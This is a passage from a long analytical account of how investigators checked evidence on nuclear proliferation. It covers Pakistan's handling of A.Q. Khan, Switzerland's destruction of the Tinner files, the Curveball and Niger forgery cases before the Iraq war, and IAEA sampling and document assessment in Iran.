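Khan knew more about the network than any other witness. On 4 February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear technology, and said that the government had not authorized it. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years and refused to let the IAEA or the United States question him. It offered to put their written questions to him and relay his answers.

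Pakistan had a legal reason for refusing. It has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states accept IAEA inspections, so it had no duty to produce a witness. It also had a military reason, since a man who had spent decades building its enrichment plants could reveal their capacity and weaknesses. And Khan was a national hero, so no Pakistani leader could hand him over to foreigners without political damage. These reasons explain why Pakistan would not let him travel or talk freely, but not why IAEA staff could not have questioned him in Islamabad only about Libya, with Pakistani officers present to stop any answer that touched on the country's own weapons.

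Critics suspected that Pakistan also wanted to protect officers or politicians who had known about the sales. Tahir's account gives this some support. The large uranium cylinder in Libya was of a type that holds about 1,600 kilograms of gas, which would be hard to load onto an aircraft unnoticed. But Tahir was repeating what Khan had told him about the flight, and the IAEA has not published the route it later established. Even if the cylinder left Pakistan by air, Khan ran his laboratory with unusual freedom and may have been able to approve the shipment himself. Only Khan and the officials around him could have settled the question, and Pakistan controlled access to all of them.

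Written questions suited Pakistan much better than they suited the IAEA. If Khan had denied arranging the cylinder in an interview, the agency's staff could have described the route and asked who had booked the cargo. With written questions, they had to disclose the route in advance, to Pakistani officials as well as to Khan, or save it for another round and wait. They also could not tell whether an answer was Khan's own or somebody had corrected it.

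Pakistan was more helpful with facts and objects than with its witness. It gave the IAEA information that helped trace the probable origin of most of the weapon documents found in Libya. The "supplier State" in the 2004 reports, evidently Pakistan, confirmed that the two newer centrifuges had come from there. It also took samples at the suspected source of the enriched uranium traces and shared the data, but the IAEA replied that it had to take its own samples to complete that investigation. The agency reached its conclusion after Pakistan sent it centrifuge parts to analyse in May 2005.

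The United States did not force Pakistan to reverse its refusal. It needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and in Afghanistan, which gave it a reason not to punish Pakistan for refusing. Its bases in the Gulf similarly give it a reason to overlook a missing chip there.

In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession, saying he had made it under pressure. He also claimed that documents recently destroyed in Switzerland would have gone "a long way" to proving his innocence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. He died in 2021. As far as the public record shows, no foreign investigator had ever questioned him about the sales.

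### Switzerland destroys the Tinner files

The documents Khan meant had belonged to Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich. Swiss authorities began arresting the three engineers in 2004 on suspicion of helping Libya's programme. In July 2006 the US attorney general told the Swiss justice minister that the seized files included designs for nuclear weapons. On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered officials to destroy everything investigators had taken from the family, and all copies.

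The cabinet said it wanted to keep the designs out of the wrong hands. A parliamentary oversight body, the Control Delegation, examined the decision in *Fall Tinner* (2009) and called it disproportionate. The danger was not acute, since the ministry had known about the designs for 16 months. Nobody had separated the designs from the rest of the evidence in time. The United States had suggested giving them to a state allowed to have nuclear weapons, with continued access for Swiss investigators, but the cabinet never discussed this. The cabinet expected that destroying the evidence would probably end the prosecution.

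The cabinet may also have wanted to keep the Tinners' work for the United States secret, which a trial would have risked exposing. Urs Tinner has said that he told the CIA in 2003 about the equipment on its way to Libya, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*. The CIA has not commented, but Switzerland's Federal Court noted in a ruling quoted by Lewis (2010) that the Tinners had also worked for the United States. In August 2007 the cabinet refused to let prosecutors pursue either the family or US intelligence officers for this work. The Control Delegation found that the cabinet had chosen to satisfy American demands, although it identified no specific harm to Swiss foreign relations that only destruction could have prevented.

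If Tinner's claim is true, the CIA would already have had a source who had worked inside Scope until the month before when it asked the Malaysian police for help in November 2003. Yet the police's list of what the CIA and MI6 told them does not mention Tinner. The police thought he removed the hard disk to hide his smuggling, but if he was an informant, he may also have been hiding that. Bolton may have been relying on a good source he could not mention when he accepted that Scope had been deceived.

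On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor found forgotten copies of the police's 2006 final report and 39 folders of attachments, including weapon designs, in his office's archive. *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the annual report of parliament's control committees, describes what followed. An IAEA expert sorted the papers in March 2009, and in May the investigating magistrate received 24 of the folders. On 24 June the cabinet decided to destroy 103 pages of weapon designs and replace them with descriptions. The Federal Criminal Court asked the cabinet to keep the pages until the case was over.

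The Swiss justice ministry said that the IAEA had recommended destroying the papers. But in its letter of 10 June, the agency said that Switzerland had to judge its own treaty obligations and that it mattered whether a state held such papers for a prosecution. The agency considered destruction the safest course once the papers had served that purpose, and it declined to store them. The ministry used this advice to justify destroying the papers before the trial.

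In July, police acting for the magistrate took a safe holding the key to the files from the Federal Criminal Police, but the government said the court order had "no effect", according to DW. The government later agreed to wait for the final judgments before destroying the copies, which by then included 58 pages on making weapons, according to Swissinfo. It is unclear how these relate to the 103 pages of 2009.

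A court convicted the Tinners in September 2012 under a shortened procedure based on an agreement with prosecutors. The judges accepted the agreement because so much evidence was gone that a full trial would probably have ended in dismissal or acquittal, according to Hirter's chronicle in the Swiss yearbook *Année politique suisse*. As a result, no Swiss court fully examined how the family's part of the network had worked. The IAEA was better placed because its experts had seen the weapon designs before the first destruction of evidence. But paper copies preserve only the text of a file, while the original disks might also have shown when somebody copied it.

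### Other customers and other copies

Investigators could not establish how many copies of the designs existed. Libya said it had received its weapon documents only on paper, a claim the IAEA considered "practically impossible" to prove or disprove. By 2008 the agency had found that members of the network held weapon information in electronic form, some of it more recent than a related document found in Iran. Such files, like the weights of an AI model, can be copied without anything going missing, so recovering one set does not show how many others exist.

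The origin of Libya's designs is better understood, though not publicly documented. Diplomats told the Taipei Times (2004) that the warhead drawings had probably come from China and that Pakistan had sold them. The IAEA said in 2008 that it knew the likely origin and route of most of the information, but named neither.

The list of customers may also be incomplete. Iran and Libya are certain, but the evidence for North Korea is weaker. Musharraf wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had also sent it nearly two dozen centrifuges, a claim that rests largely on Pakistan's word. To rule out a fourth customer, investigators would have had to add up what every workshop made and subtract what the known customers received. Even complete factory records might not have been enough, because the network moved goods between customers. Much of the equipment Libya ordered in 1991 stayed in storage in Dubai,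 where Iranian scientists saw it and received some of it.

The origin of the uranium gas in Libya also remains unexplained. The IAEA analysed its impurities and compared them with historical records of similar material, but found no match. In 2004 an agency official told the Arms Control Association that there was "uncorroborated information", but no proof, that North Korea had supplied Libya with nuclear material. Tahir's account pointed to Pakistan. Both could be true, since gas from one country can travel through another.

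### Resolution 1540 and the Strategic Trade Act

The Malaysian police argued that Scope had broken no law, and here they were probably right. Malaysia's nuclear licensing law did not cover the seized parts, and the country had not signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, under which states report exports of specialized nuclear equipment. Even if the managers had known everything, prosecutors might have struggled to find an offence that covered the export.

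Other countries had similar gaps. On 28 April 2004, less than ten weeks after the police published their findings, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges every state to prohibit private groups and individuals from acquiring or supplying nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also control exports, transit, re-export and brokering of related materials, and report to a committee on what they have done. The resolution binds countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Pakistan, which voted for it as a Council member. But it gives nobody the right to inspect factories or question witnesses, and each state decides which controls are "appropriate" and "effective".

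Malaysia took six years to pass a general export control law, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The Act requires permits to export listed goods or move them through the country, and it regulates brokers. Centrifuge casings are on the international control lists that such laws follow, so a company in Scope's position would now need a permit to export them, whatever its customer said they were for. Under the Act, Tahir would have had to name an end user, and Malaysian officials could have asked Dubai whether the end user existed and had any use for thousands of aluminium casings.

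For goods not on the list, the act relies on the exporter to report a suspected weapons use. Malaysia applied this duty to AI chips in its July 2025 permit rule. A factory manager may suspect nothing if his consultant takes the drawings home every night, although a prosecutor could ask why the manager never demanded to see them.

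## Iraq, 2001–2003: an informant no one else could question, and forged uranium papers

In Libya, inspectors could compare what Khan's associates said with crates of centrifuge parts. Governments had no such goods to examine when they judged two claims about Iraqi weapons before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. One claim came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany whom American officers could not question, and the other from papers describing a sale of uranium by Niger. Both reached Washington through allied intelligence services. The engineer had invented his story, and the papers were forgeries.

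The fullest public account of both cases is *Case Study*, a chapter in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a US presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The commission had access to the intelligence files but did not name the foreign services. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies the service that held the engineer as Germany's.

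### The reports from Germany

The engineer, code-named Curveball, wanted asylum. He told German officers that in 1995 Iraq had started a secret programme to make biological weapons in mobile plants, which UN inspectors would have trouble finding. He said that one plant had been in production since 1997 and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

The German service passed its records of these conversations to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collects information from people. Defense HUMINT circulated 95 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, and the CIA circulated five more in 2000.

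Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether the informant was honest. It saw itself as a "conduit" and left that judgement to the analysts who read the reports. CIA analysts believed him largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. American contractors reproduced his design and found that it worked, but this did not show that the plant existed, because a chemical engineer can describe a workable plant that no one has built.

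The German service said Curveball would refuse to speak to Americans and knew no English. In May 2000 it let one American, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA, see him to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

### What the Germans told the Americans

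By early 2001 the German service was reporting that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA it believed much of what he said but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator.

The bluntest warning came at a lunch in late September or early October 2002, when the head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service asked that service's representative for access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative called Curveball "crazy" and said that he had had a breakdown and might be making things up. The representative also said that his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment.

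The service's official answers were milder. On 20 December 2002 it again refused to let Americans question Curveball, but agreed that they could use his information publicly if they protected him. In late January 2003 the CIA asked for transcripts of his interviews, and its station replied that the service had not been able to verify what he said. A CIA email of 3 February said that the service could not vouch for the information and worried that he might not have had direct access to it.

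The account of the lunch conversation rests mainly on the division chief's memory, although a colleague recalled hearing about it from him. The January and February messages are better evidence because CIA officers wrote them before the war. They confirm that the Germans had admitted they could not verify the informant's story, but not that the Germans had called him a liar. The German service still officially stood by his reports when the commission finished its work.

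### A wall across the road

Analysts could check part of Curveball's account against satellite images without Germany's permission. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images of a site he had described showed a wall where he said the trailers drove in and out. CIA analysts discounted this evidence. Most took the wall to be temporary because the Iraqis had once broken and rebuilt part of it, and some suggested that Iraq had put it up to deceive them.

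UN inspectors visited the site on 9 February 2003, more than a month before the invasion. They found the wall was permanent and saw nothing to support his account. According to the images, the wall had stood there since May 1997, so he had probably not seen the site since then.

The analysts had reason to suspect deception because Iraq had hidden much of its weapons work before 1991. But they assumed it so readily that no failed search could count as evidence against Curveball's claims. In a September 2001 memorandum, the CIA took years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the mobile plants were "well hidden".

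### Four sources for the mobile plants

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It attributed its information on the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources" and called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

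On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council, citing four people.

| Source, as Powell described him | Reports on mobile plants | What became of the information |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical engineer who had been present during production (Curveball) | About 100 | The CIA and Defense HUMINT withdrew it in 2004 |
| A civil engineer who knew the details | 1 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
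| An Iraqi major who had defected | 1 | Defense HUMINT had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
| A source "in a position to know" | 1 | The CIA later found that he was not the direct source of the information |

The major's claim remained in use because Defense HUMINT had warned people about him but had not withdrawn his report. The estimate took the claim from a Vanity Fair article that quoted him as an unnamed defector. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended two meetings to check Powell's speech but did not realize that the passage came from the major.

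Nobody told Powell about the doubts over Curveball either. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and had raised the problem with the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet denied this. McLaughlin said in a statement that he did not know before the speech that the material came from a likely fabricator, and would never have let Powell use it if he had known. The WMD Commission was confident that some form of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, but not that he had heard them in full.

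The division chief had at first thought the lunch conversation was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other good sources. The estimate's wording gave readers the impression that they did.

### How Curveball's story collapsed

In April and May 2003, coalition forces in Iraq found two trailers. Curveball looked at photographs of them and picked out parts that he said resembled those in the mobile plants. A CIA paper in May presented the trailers as evidence of a biological weapons programme. The trailers were supposed to confirm Curveball's own story, so his identification was not an independent check. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

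CIA analysts in Iraq then spoke to people who knew him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year the programme supposedly began. Relatives said he had been abroad in the second half of 1998, the period in which he claimed to have witnessed the fatal accident. Travel records had confirmed his absence by January 2004.

Tenet had asked the Germans again for access in November 2003, citing discrepancies like these. The head of their service agreed in December, although several of his senior officers threatened to resign. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. In May, the agency declared his reports fabricated. It suspected that he had lied to speed up his asylum claim, and found no sign that anybody had directed him.

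### The "verbatim text" of a uranium sale

The claim about Niger also began with reports from a foreign service, usually identified as Italy's military intelligence. The CIA received three between October 2001 and March 2002. One included the purported "verbatim text" of a July 2000 agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. It also described plans by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican for an official visit to Niger in 1999. The CIA already had reports from 1999 about preparations for that visit, which seemed to support the story. But a forger who knew about a real visit could easily have invented a sale to go with it.

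Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and in February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract and would have known if there had been one. The former prime minister also recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He let the subject drop because of UN sanctions.

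The Washington Times (2004) quotes a Senate committee's finding that Wilson's report made the original reports on the deal more credible to most analysts. They were wrong to see it as support for a sale. The former prime minister's account gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in uranium, but it was evidence against an agreement.

### From Rome to the inspectors

On 9 October 2002, about a week after the estimate went to press, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of papers that included the supposed agreement. That month, the State Department's intelligence bureau told other agencies that it seriously doubted the papers were authentic. The CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for copies until months later, although another CIA office had had access to them since October.

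In mid-January 2003 those analysts were still citing Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium, without mentioning the doubts. On 28 January President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa".

The United States gave the papers to the IAEA in February, about four months after they reached the embassy. The CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) shows that US officials warned the inspectors that they "could not confirm these reports" and had questions about some of the claims. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic". According to the WMD Commission, the IAEA had recognized them as forgeries immediately after reviewing them.

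The inspectors compared the form, layout, contents and signatures of the papers with those of genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Outside experts agreed with their conclusion. The table lists the errors the commission recorded and what someone would need to find each one.

| Part of the papers | What to compare it with | What was wrong |
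|---|---|---|
| The date of a meeting | A calendar | "Wednesday, July 7, 2000" was a Friday |
| The law authorizing the agreement | Niger's current laws | The provision was out of date |
| Officials' titles and the names of offices | Records of who held which post | Some were incorrect |
| Letterheads and stamps | Genuine letters from the same offices | Both had irregularities |
| Signatures | Genuine signatures by the same people | Somebody had forged them |

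Niger and Iraq also denied any sale, but their denials proved little because both would have had reason to hide one. Niger's old letters were far more useful because the inspectors could compare them with the suspect papers line by line. Anyone who distrusted the letters could still check the dates in the suspect papers against a calendar.

The CIA could probably have found some of these errors a year earlier. According to the commission, the "verbatim text" that the agency received in February 2002 contained mistakes that were also in the forged papers. A typed copy would not reproduce a stamp or signature, but it would repeat a wrong title, an obsolete law or an impossible date. The CIA did not withdraw any of the reports until April 2003. It then withdrew two and reissued the third with a warning, because the third contained information that was not in the forged papers.

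After the forgeries were exposed, DIA told the Office of the Secretary of Defense that other information supported the claim. It was relying on Wilson's report and on another report that a warehouse in Benin held uranium for Iraq. Months earlier, a Defense HUMINT officer had looked inside the warehouse and seen what appeared to be bales of cotton.

### Britain's separate claim

The British government stood by its claim, first published in September 2002, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. According to Lynne Jones, a Labour member of Parliament, the government said that it had evidence from another government's intelligence service and that the forgeries did not affect this evidence.

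In July 2004 a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, called the claim "well-founded". The Los Angeles Times (2004) printed its reasons. All sides accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and Britain had intelligence from "several different sources" that they had gone to acquire uranium. The review considered this credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. It found no conclusive evidence of a purchase, but said the government had never claimed one. The review also noted that Iraq had bought uranium ore from Niger in the late 1970s (reproduced in *Niger Uranium, Some Background III*, 2005).

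Butler also argued that the forgeries did not undermine the British assessment, because Britain did not have them when it made that assessment. This argument is weak because the CIA did not have the papers in February 2002 either, yet it had already received a report based on them. Butler's case therefore depends on whether the "several different sources" were really independent of the forgeries and of each other. The public cannot examine the files that were available to him.

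The evidence found in Iraq weighs against the British claim. *The search for WMD*, a chapter in the report of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, notes that the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. The group did find one offer of uranium, which Iraq had turned down because of sanctions. These findings do not refute the claim, because an exploratory conversation in Niger might have left no trace in Baghdad. But the public evidence establishes only that the visit took place and does not show its purpose.

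Butler was more critical of the intelligence on biological weapons. The Acronym Institute's summary of his report says that British intelligence had to withdraw claims of recent Iraqi production of biological agents because the sources were unreliable. doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Butler Review* says the review found that reports from an unnamed foreign country on Iraqi chemical and biological production were "seriously flawed".

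### How one source comes to look like several

Suppose an intelligence service in Rome obtains a forged contract and sends a summary to London and Paris. Each removes details that might identify the source and sends its own version to Washington. If Rome also reports to Washington directly, an analyst there has false corroboration, with three differently worded reports from three governments all based on the same forgery.

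Something similar happened with Curveball. In 2001 the services that had received his information met and all judged the core of it "reliable". In December 2002 a CIA memorandum listed, among the reasons to trust him, that several foreign services thought well of him. But those services had been reading accounts from the same man, so their agreement didn't show that any of them had learned about the mobile plants from another source.

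The Niger story also seemed to gain support as governments repeated it. ElBaradei said that "a number of States" had provided the papers. Bush attributed the uranium claim to Britain, which attributed its evidence to another government. Listeners might have counted three governments without being able to tell how many original sources there were.

The third-party rule makes such duplication hard to detect. The analyst in Washington could ask London where its report came from, but London would need Rome's consent to answer. He would also need Rome's consent to describe its report to London for comparison. Services have good reasons for this secrecy, since a few details can identify an informant and get him killed. The CIA feared for the family Curveball had left in Iraq.

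The commission also found that US agencies generally could not tell whether the source of a foreign service's report had links to the Iraqi National Congress. This exile group wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown and had introduced the discredited major to DIA.

Shared mistakes can sometimes reveal that two reports come from the same source. Two independent witnesses may both be right because they saw the same event, but they are unlikely to invent the same wrong title or cite the same obsolete law. Investigators used such mistakes to connect the "verbatim text" with the forged papers. The method works only after somebody has found the mistakes, and each service may have rewritten its report enough to remove them.

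False corroboration can also spread from one subject to another. Curveball's reports about mobile biological plants did not cover chemical weapons, but some analysts who had doubted that Iraq had large chemical stocks became more confident after reading about the plants. One told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about biological ones.

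### Testing a paper and testing a person

Anyone who receives a document can test it without knowing who supplied it, as the IAEA did. Several experts can also examine copies at once, even if they don't trust each other. Only someone with access to an informant can ask him follow-up questions, show him a photograph, or return a week later to see whether his answer has changed. The German service had that access to Curveball, while the Americans had only the service's written account of what he had said.

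But lack of access explains only part of the failure. American analysts had pictures of the wall in 2001 and dismissed them. They also misread the intelligence that seemed to support Curveball. According to a CIA officer who argued against using his reports, it showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. Some of what he said was also available in published sources.

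The CIA could not question the informant, but it could have asked much earlier for transcripts of his interviews with German officers. These would have shown whether the officers had suggested answers to him and whether his story had changed. The agency requested the transcripts on 24 January 2003 and wanted them within three days. By then, his reports were three years old and Powell's speech was less than two weeks away.

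## Iran: member states' information and the IAEA's own samples

The IAEA exposed the Niger uranium papers as forgeries by comparing them with genuine letters from Niger's government. In Iran, other governments gave it a far larger set of documents, and the Iranian officials under suspicion were the people best placed to supply genuine papers for comparison. But IAEA inspectors in Iran could also wipe surfaces for traces of material that had been there, so the agency could test some claims without trusting either Iran or the governments that supplied the documents.

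As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran must declare all its nuclear material. In February 2003 it acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz and had made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. It denied having tested any centrifuge with uranium.

### From a cotton cloth to a country of origin

To take environmental samples, an inspector wipes a bench, a ventilation duct or a machine with clean cotton cloths from a sealed kit, then seals each cloth in its own bag. The inspector takes several samples from each place so that a second laboratory can repeat the analysis. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, screens the cloths and sends some to laboratories in member states under code numbers, so that the analysts do not know which country the samples came from.

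The analysts then look for single particles of uranium. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, to measure the share of each isotope. The analysts test particles one at a time because one grain of bomb-grade uranium among thousands of natural ones would hardly change the average for the whole cloth.

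Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a higher share means somebody has enriched it. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature but forms in reactors, so its presence suggests that an enrichment plant used uranium recovered from spent fuel. Plants in several countries could produce the same level of uranium-235, so analysts compare all the isotopes to match a particle with a suspected source.

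Particles are also hard to remove. Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at Kalaye in March 2003, and when it admitted them in August, it had already moved equipment out and renovated one of the buildings. The cloths still picked up low-enriched uranium and highly enriched uranium (HEU, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235). Neither was consistent with the material Iran had declared, as the IAEA told Iranian officials that September.

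In October 2003 Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye. It said it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2 percent, and that the more highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. The United States alleged that Iran had made the material itself.

### Three levels of enrichment

By November 2004 inspectors had taken about 300 samples. The table gives the main results from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004).

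| Where the particles were | What they contained |
|---|---|
| Imported centrifuge parts, and rotors assembled from them | Low-enriched uranium and HEU, with many particles at about 54 percent |
| Parts made in Iran | Mostly low-enriched uranium |
| Mainly one room at Kalaye, and balancing machines that had stood in the workshop | Many particles at about 36 percent |
| Imported parts in storage, and the Kalaye workshop | Levels up to about 70 percent, with practically no depleted uranium |

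The first result supported Iran's explanation, and so did the lack of depleted uranium. Enriching natural uranium to 70 percent leaves well over 100 kilograms of depleted uranium for every kilogram of product, so a secret plant starting from natural uranium should have left traces of both the product and the depleted uranium.

The other particles were harder to explain. If parts made in Iran had never touched foreign uranium, the particles on them would suggest that Iran had enriched some itself. The IAEA thought that inspection equipment used on both imported and Iranian-made parts might have carried particles between them. The 36 percent particles were also oddly concentrated, since particles that arrived on imported parts should have turned up wherever Iran had kept those parts. An earlier IAEA report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure*, had said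 that the contamination in a room at Kalaye suggested "more than just trace quantities" of such material. The Soviet Union had used uranium enriched to 36 percent in research reactor fuel, which raised the possibility of a source other than Pakistan.

### The parts that Pakistan chose

Most of the imported parts came from Pakistan, through Khan's network. Pakistan would not let the IAEA question Khan, but it supplied its own test results. Some showed raised uranium-236, though at a different level from the particles in Iran, and they implied that not all the HEU had come from Pakistan. The IAEA could not tell how carefully Pakistan had sampled or what it had left out, so it asked to take its own samples from the equipment.

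On 21 May 2005 the IAEA received centrifuge components from a state it did not name. The Associated Press identified the state as Pakistan in *Tests Support Iran’s Claims on Uranium* (2005), published in the Los Angeles Times. The laboratory at Seibersdorf had analysed swipes from the components by early August. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), dated 2 September, the agency concluded that the results "tend, on balance, to support Iran's statement about the foreign origin of most" of the HEU contamination.

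The IAEA took its measurements on parts that Pakistan had chosen. That choice casts much less doubt on a match than it would on a failure to match. To fake a match, Pakistan would have had to put particles with the right mixture of isotopes on the parts before sending them. It had the means, since it makes HEU and the IAEA had published the main enrichment levels six months earlier. But it had little reason to, because a match confirmed that Pakistani equipment had gone to Iran and helped Iran answer an American accusation.

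If the parts had carried no 36 percent particles, the IAEA would have learned little. Pakistan might never have enriched uranium to that level, or it might have sent parts from a different section of its plant. Inspectors could have tried to find out by choosing machines in the plant themselves, but they would then have seen how Pakistan makes material for its bombs. Sending parts to Vienna let Pakistan help with the Iranian question without opening its plants, but any particle without a match could still have come from Pakistan, a third country or Iran.

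The word "most" in the conclusion reflects the IAEA's statement that it could not reach a definitive finding on all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium. The agency had also sampled a place in another country where, according to Iran, the network had stored the parts in the mid-1990s. It reported in November 2005 that these samples contained no trace of nuclear material. This result did not support Iran's account, but it did not refute it either, since sealed crates might have left nothing behind after ten years. In January 2006 the agency was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the HEU.

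Even a complete match would have explained only where the particles came from. Radio Farda (2004), citing the Washington Post, reported that the early findings supported Iran's account of the imports but did not rule out a hidden weapons programme. A country can buy contaminated centrifuges and also run a secret plant that nobody has sampled.

For some claims the IAEA needed no comparison from abroad. Iran said it had finished separating plutonium in 1993. Plutonium dates itself, because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemists remove the americium when they purify plutonium, which restarts the clock. After *t* years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is:

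2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

A solution purified 12 years ago would have a ratio of about 0.79, and one purified six years ago about 0.34. The IAEA found that Iran's solutions appeared younger than the 12 to 16 years it had declared. Iran then said that it had purified the solution in one bottle in 1995 and the other in 1998, and that it had not counted the purification as part of the original research.

### A thousand pages about a warhead

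In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of documents that came from the United States. The agency called them the "alleged studies". They described three lines of work: making "green salt" (uranium tetrafluoride, a step towards uranium metal or the gas that centrifuges use), testing high explosives, and redesigning the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile to hold a new payload. The collection had more than a thousand pages and included letters, engineering drawings and videos.

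Swipe samples could not verify most of this, because a detonator or a missile drawing need not involve any uranium. The IAEA also said in September 2005 that its legal authority to investigate possible weapons work was limited unless there was a link to nuclear material. It could ask to visit a military workshop, but Iran could treat granting access as voluntary.

In an annex to its November 2011 report, the agency explained how it had judged the documents (IAEA (2011)). It first checked whether they were consistent with each other over time and whether the technical content made sense. It found ordinary working correspondence of the kind a real programme produces. It then asked the state that had supplied the documents about its forensic tests and sources.

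These checks would probably have caught a careless forger, since a thousand connected pages leave many chances for mistakes. A government with its own weapons engineers could produce a much better forgery. American contractors had also found Curveball's plant technically workable, though it did not exist. The supplier had also run the forensic tests itself, so the agency could ask how they were done but was still relying on an interested party.

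The wider comparison was more valuable. More than ten states had sent information, including procurement and financial records and details of foreign travel by people said to be involved. These records agreed with the documents on dates, names and technical content. A bank payment or a supplier's order can be checked against the files of a company that had no part in preparing the documents. The number of states alone proves little, since several may have been passing on the same report, as with Curveball.

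The IAEA also had its own evidence. It had satellite images and had interviewed people involved in the work, including a leading figure in the Khan network. Iran had confirmed some of the names, places and organizations in the documents. Iran also said it had developed fast "exploding bridgewire" detonators, which can set off several charges almost simultaneously, as one type of nuclear weapon requires. It had fired two or three together to within about a millionth of a second, but said they were for civil and conventional military uses, so the dispute was over their purpose.

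The agency judged the information "overall, credible". It concluded that Iran had carried out weapons-related work in a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of that work might still be going on.

### Iran's charge of forgery

Iran had replied in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment that called the documents forged and concentrated on faults in their form. It also objected that the United States had not allowed the IAEA to hand over the documents, so Iranian experts saw only electronic versions in a slide presentation and had three days to review them, according to an Iranian statement that Iran Watch published as *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to the IAEA's head that the United States had never given the agency originals because it had none, according to the International Business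 Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*.

The complaint about access was fair. Someone accused on the basis of a document needs to see it to show that a stamp is wrong or that the supposed author was abroad that day. The United States may have withheld the documents to protect its source, but that left the IAEA asking Iran to answer evidence that Iran could not examine properly.

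Soltanieh's inference was weaker. A spy who copies files from a computer has no originals to hand over, so one would expect no originals whether the documents were stolen or invented.

Critics outside Iran made the same argument. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) contrasted the agency's scrutiny of the Niger papers with its apparent lack of concern that the Iranian documents bore no security markings or seals. It also reported that Iran had given the IAEA evidence that handwritten notes linking an engineering company to the secret work had been forged on a letter of May 2003. Another Common Dreams article (2009) described a struggle between two IAEA departments over whether to admit that the agency could not vouch for the documents.

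Missing seals would suggest forgery in a signed contract between governments, as in the Niger case, but they are weaker evidence of it in engineers' drafts. The charge about the letter is more serious because it is specific. But a copy without the handwritten notes would not prove that somebody had forged them, since an official may write on one copy and file another. Iran could have helped its case by producing genuine papers from the same offices and dates. Instead it conceded some facts and dismissed the rest, and the IAEA found many of its answers imprecise, incomplete or contradictory.

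### Parchin and the final assessment

In 2015, when Iran reached a nuclear deal with six world powers, it also agreed with the IAEA on a timetable for settling the remaining questions. The IAEA published the resulting *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* that December.

The hardest site to verify was Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran. Inspectors had visited it twice in 2005, choosing areas from satellite images, and found nothing unusual. Member states later told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran had installed a large steel cylinder for explosives tests in a part of the complex that the inspectors had not chosen. The agency asked for access in February 2012. Over the next three years, satellite images showed workers shrouding the building, replacing part of the roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground.

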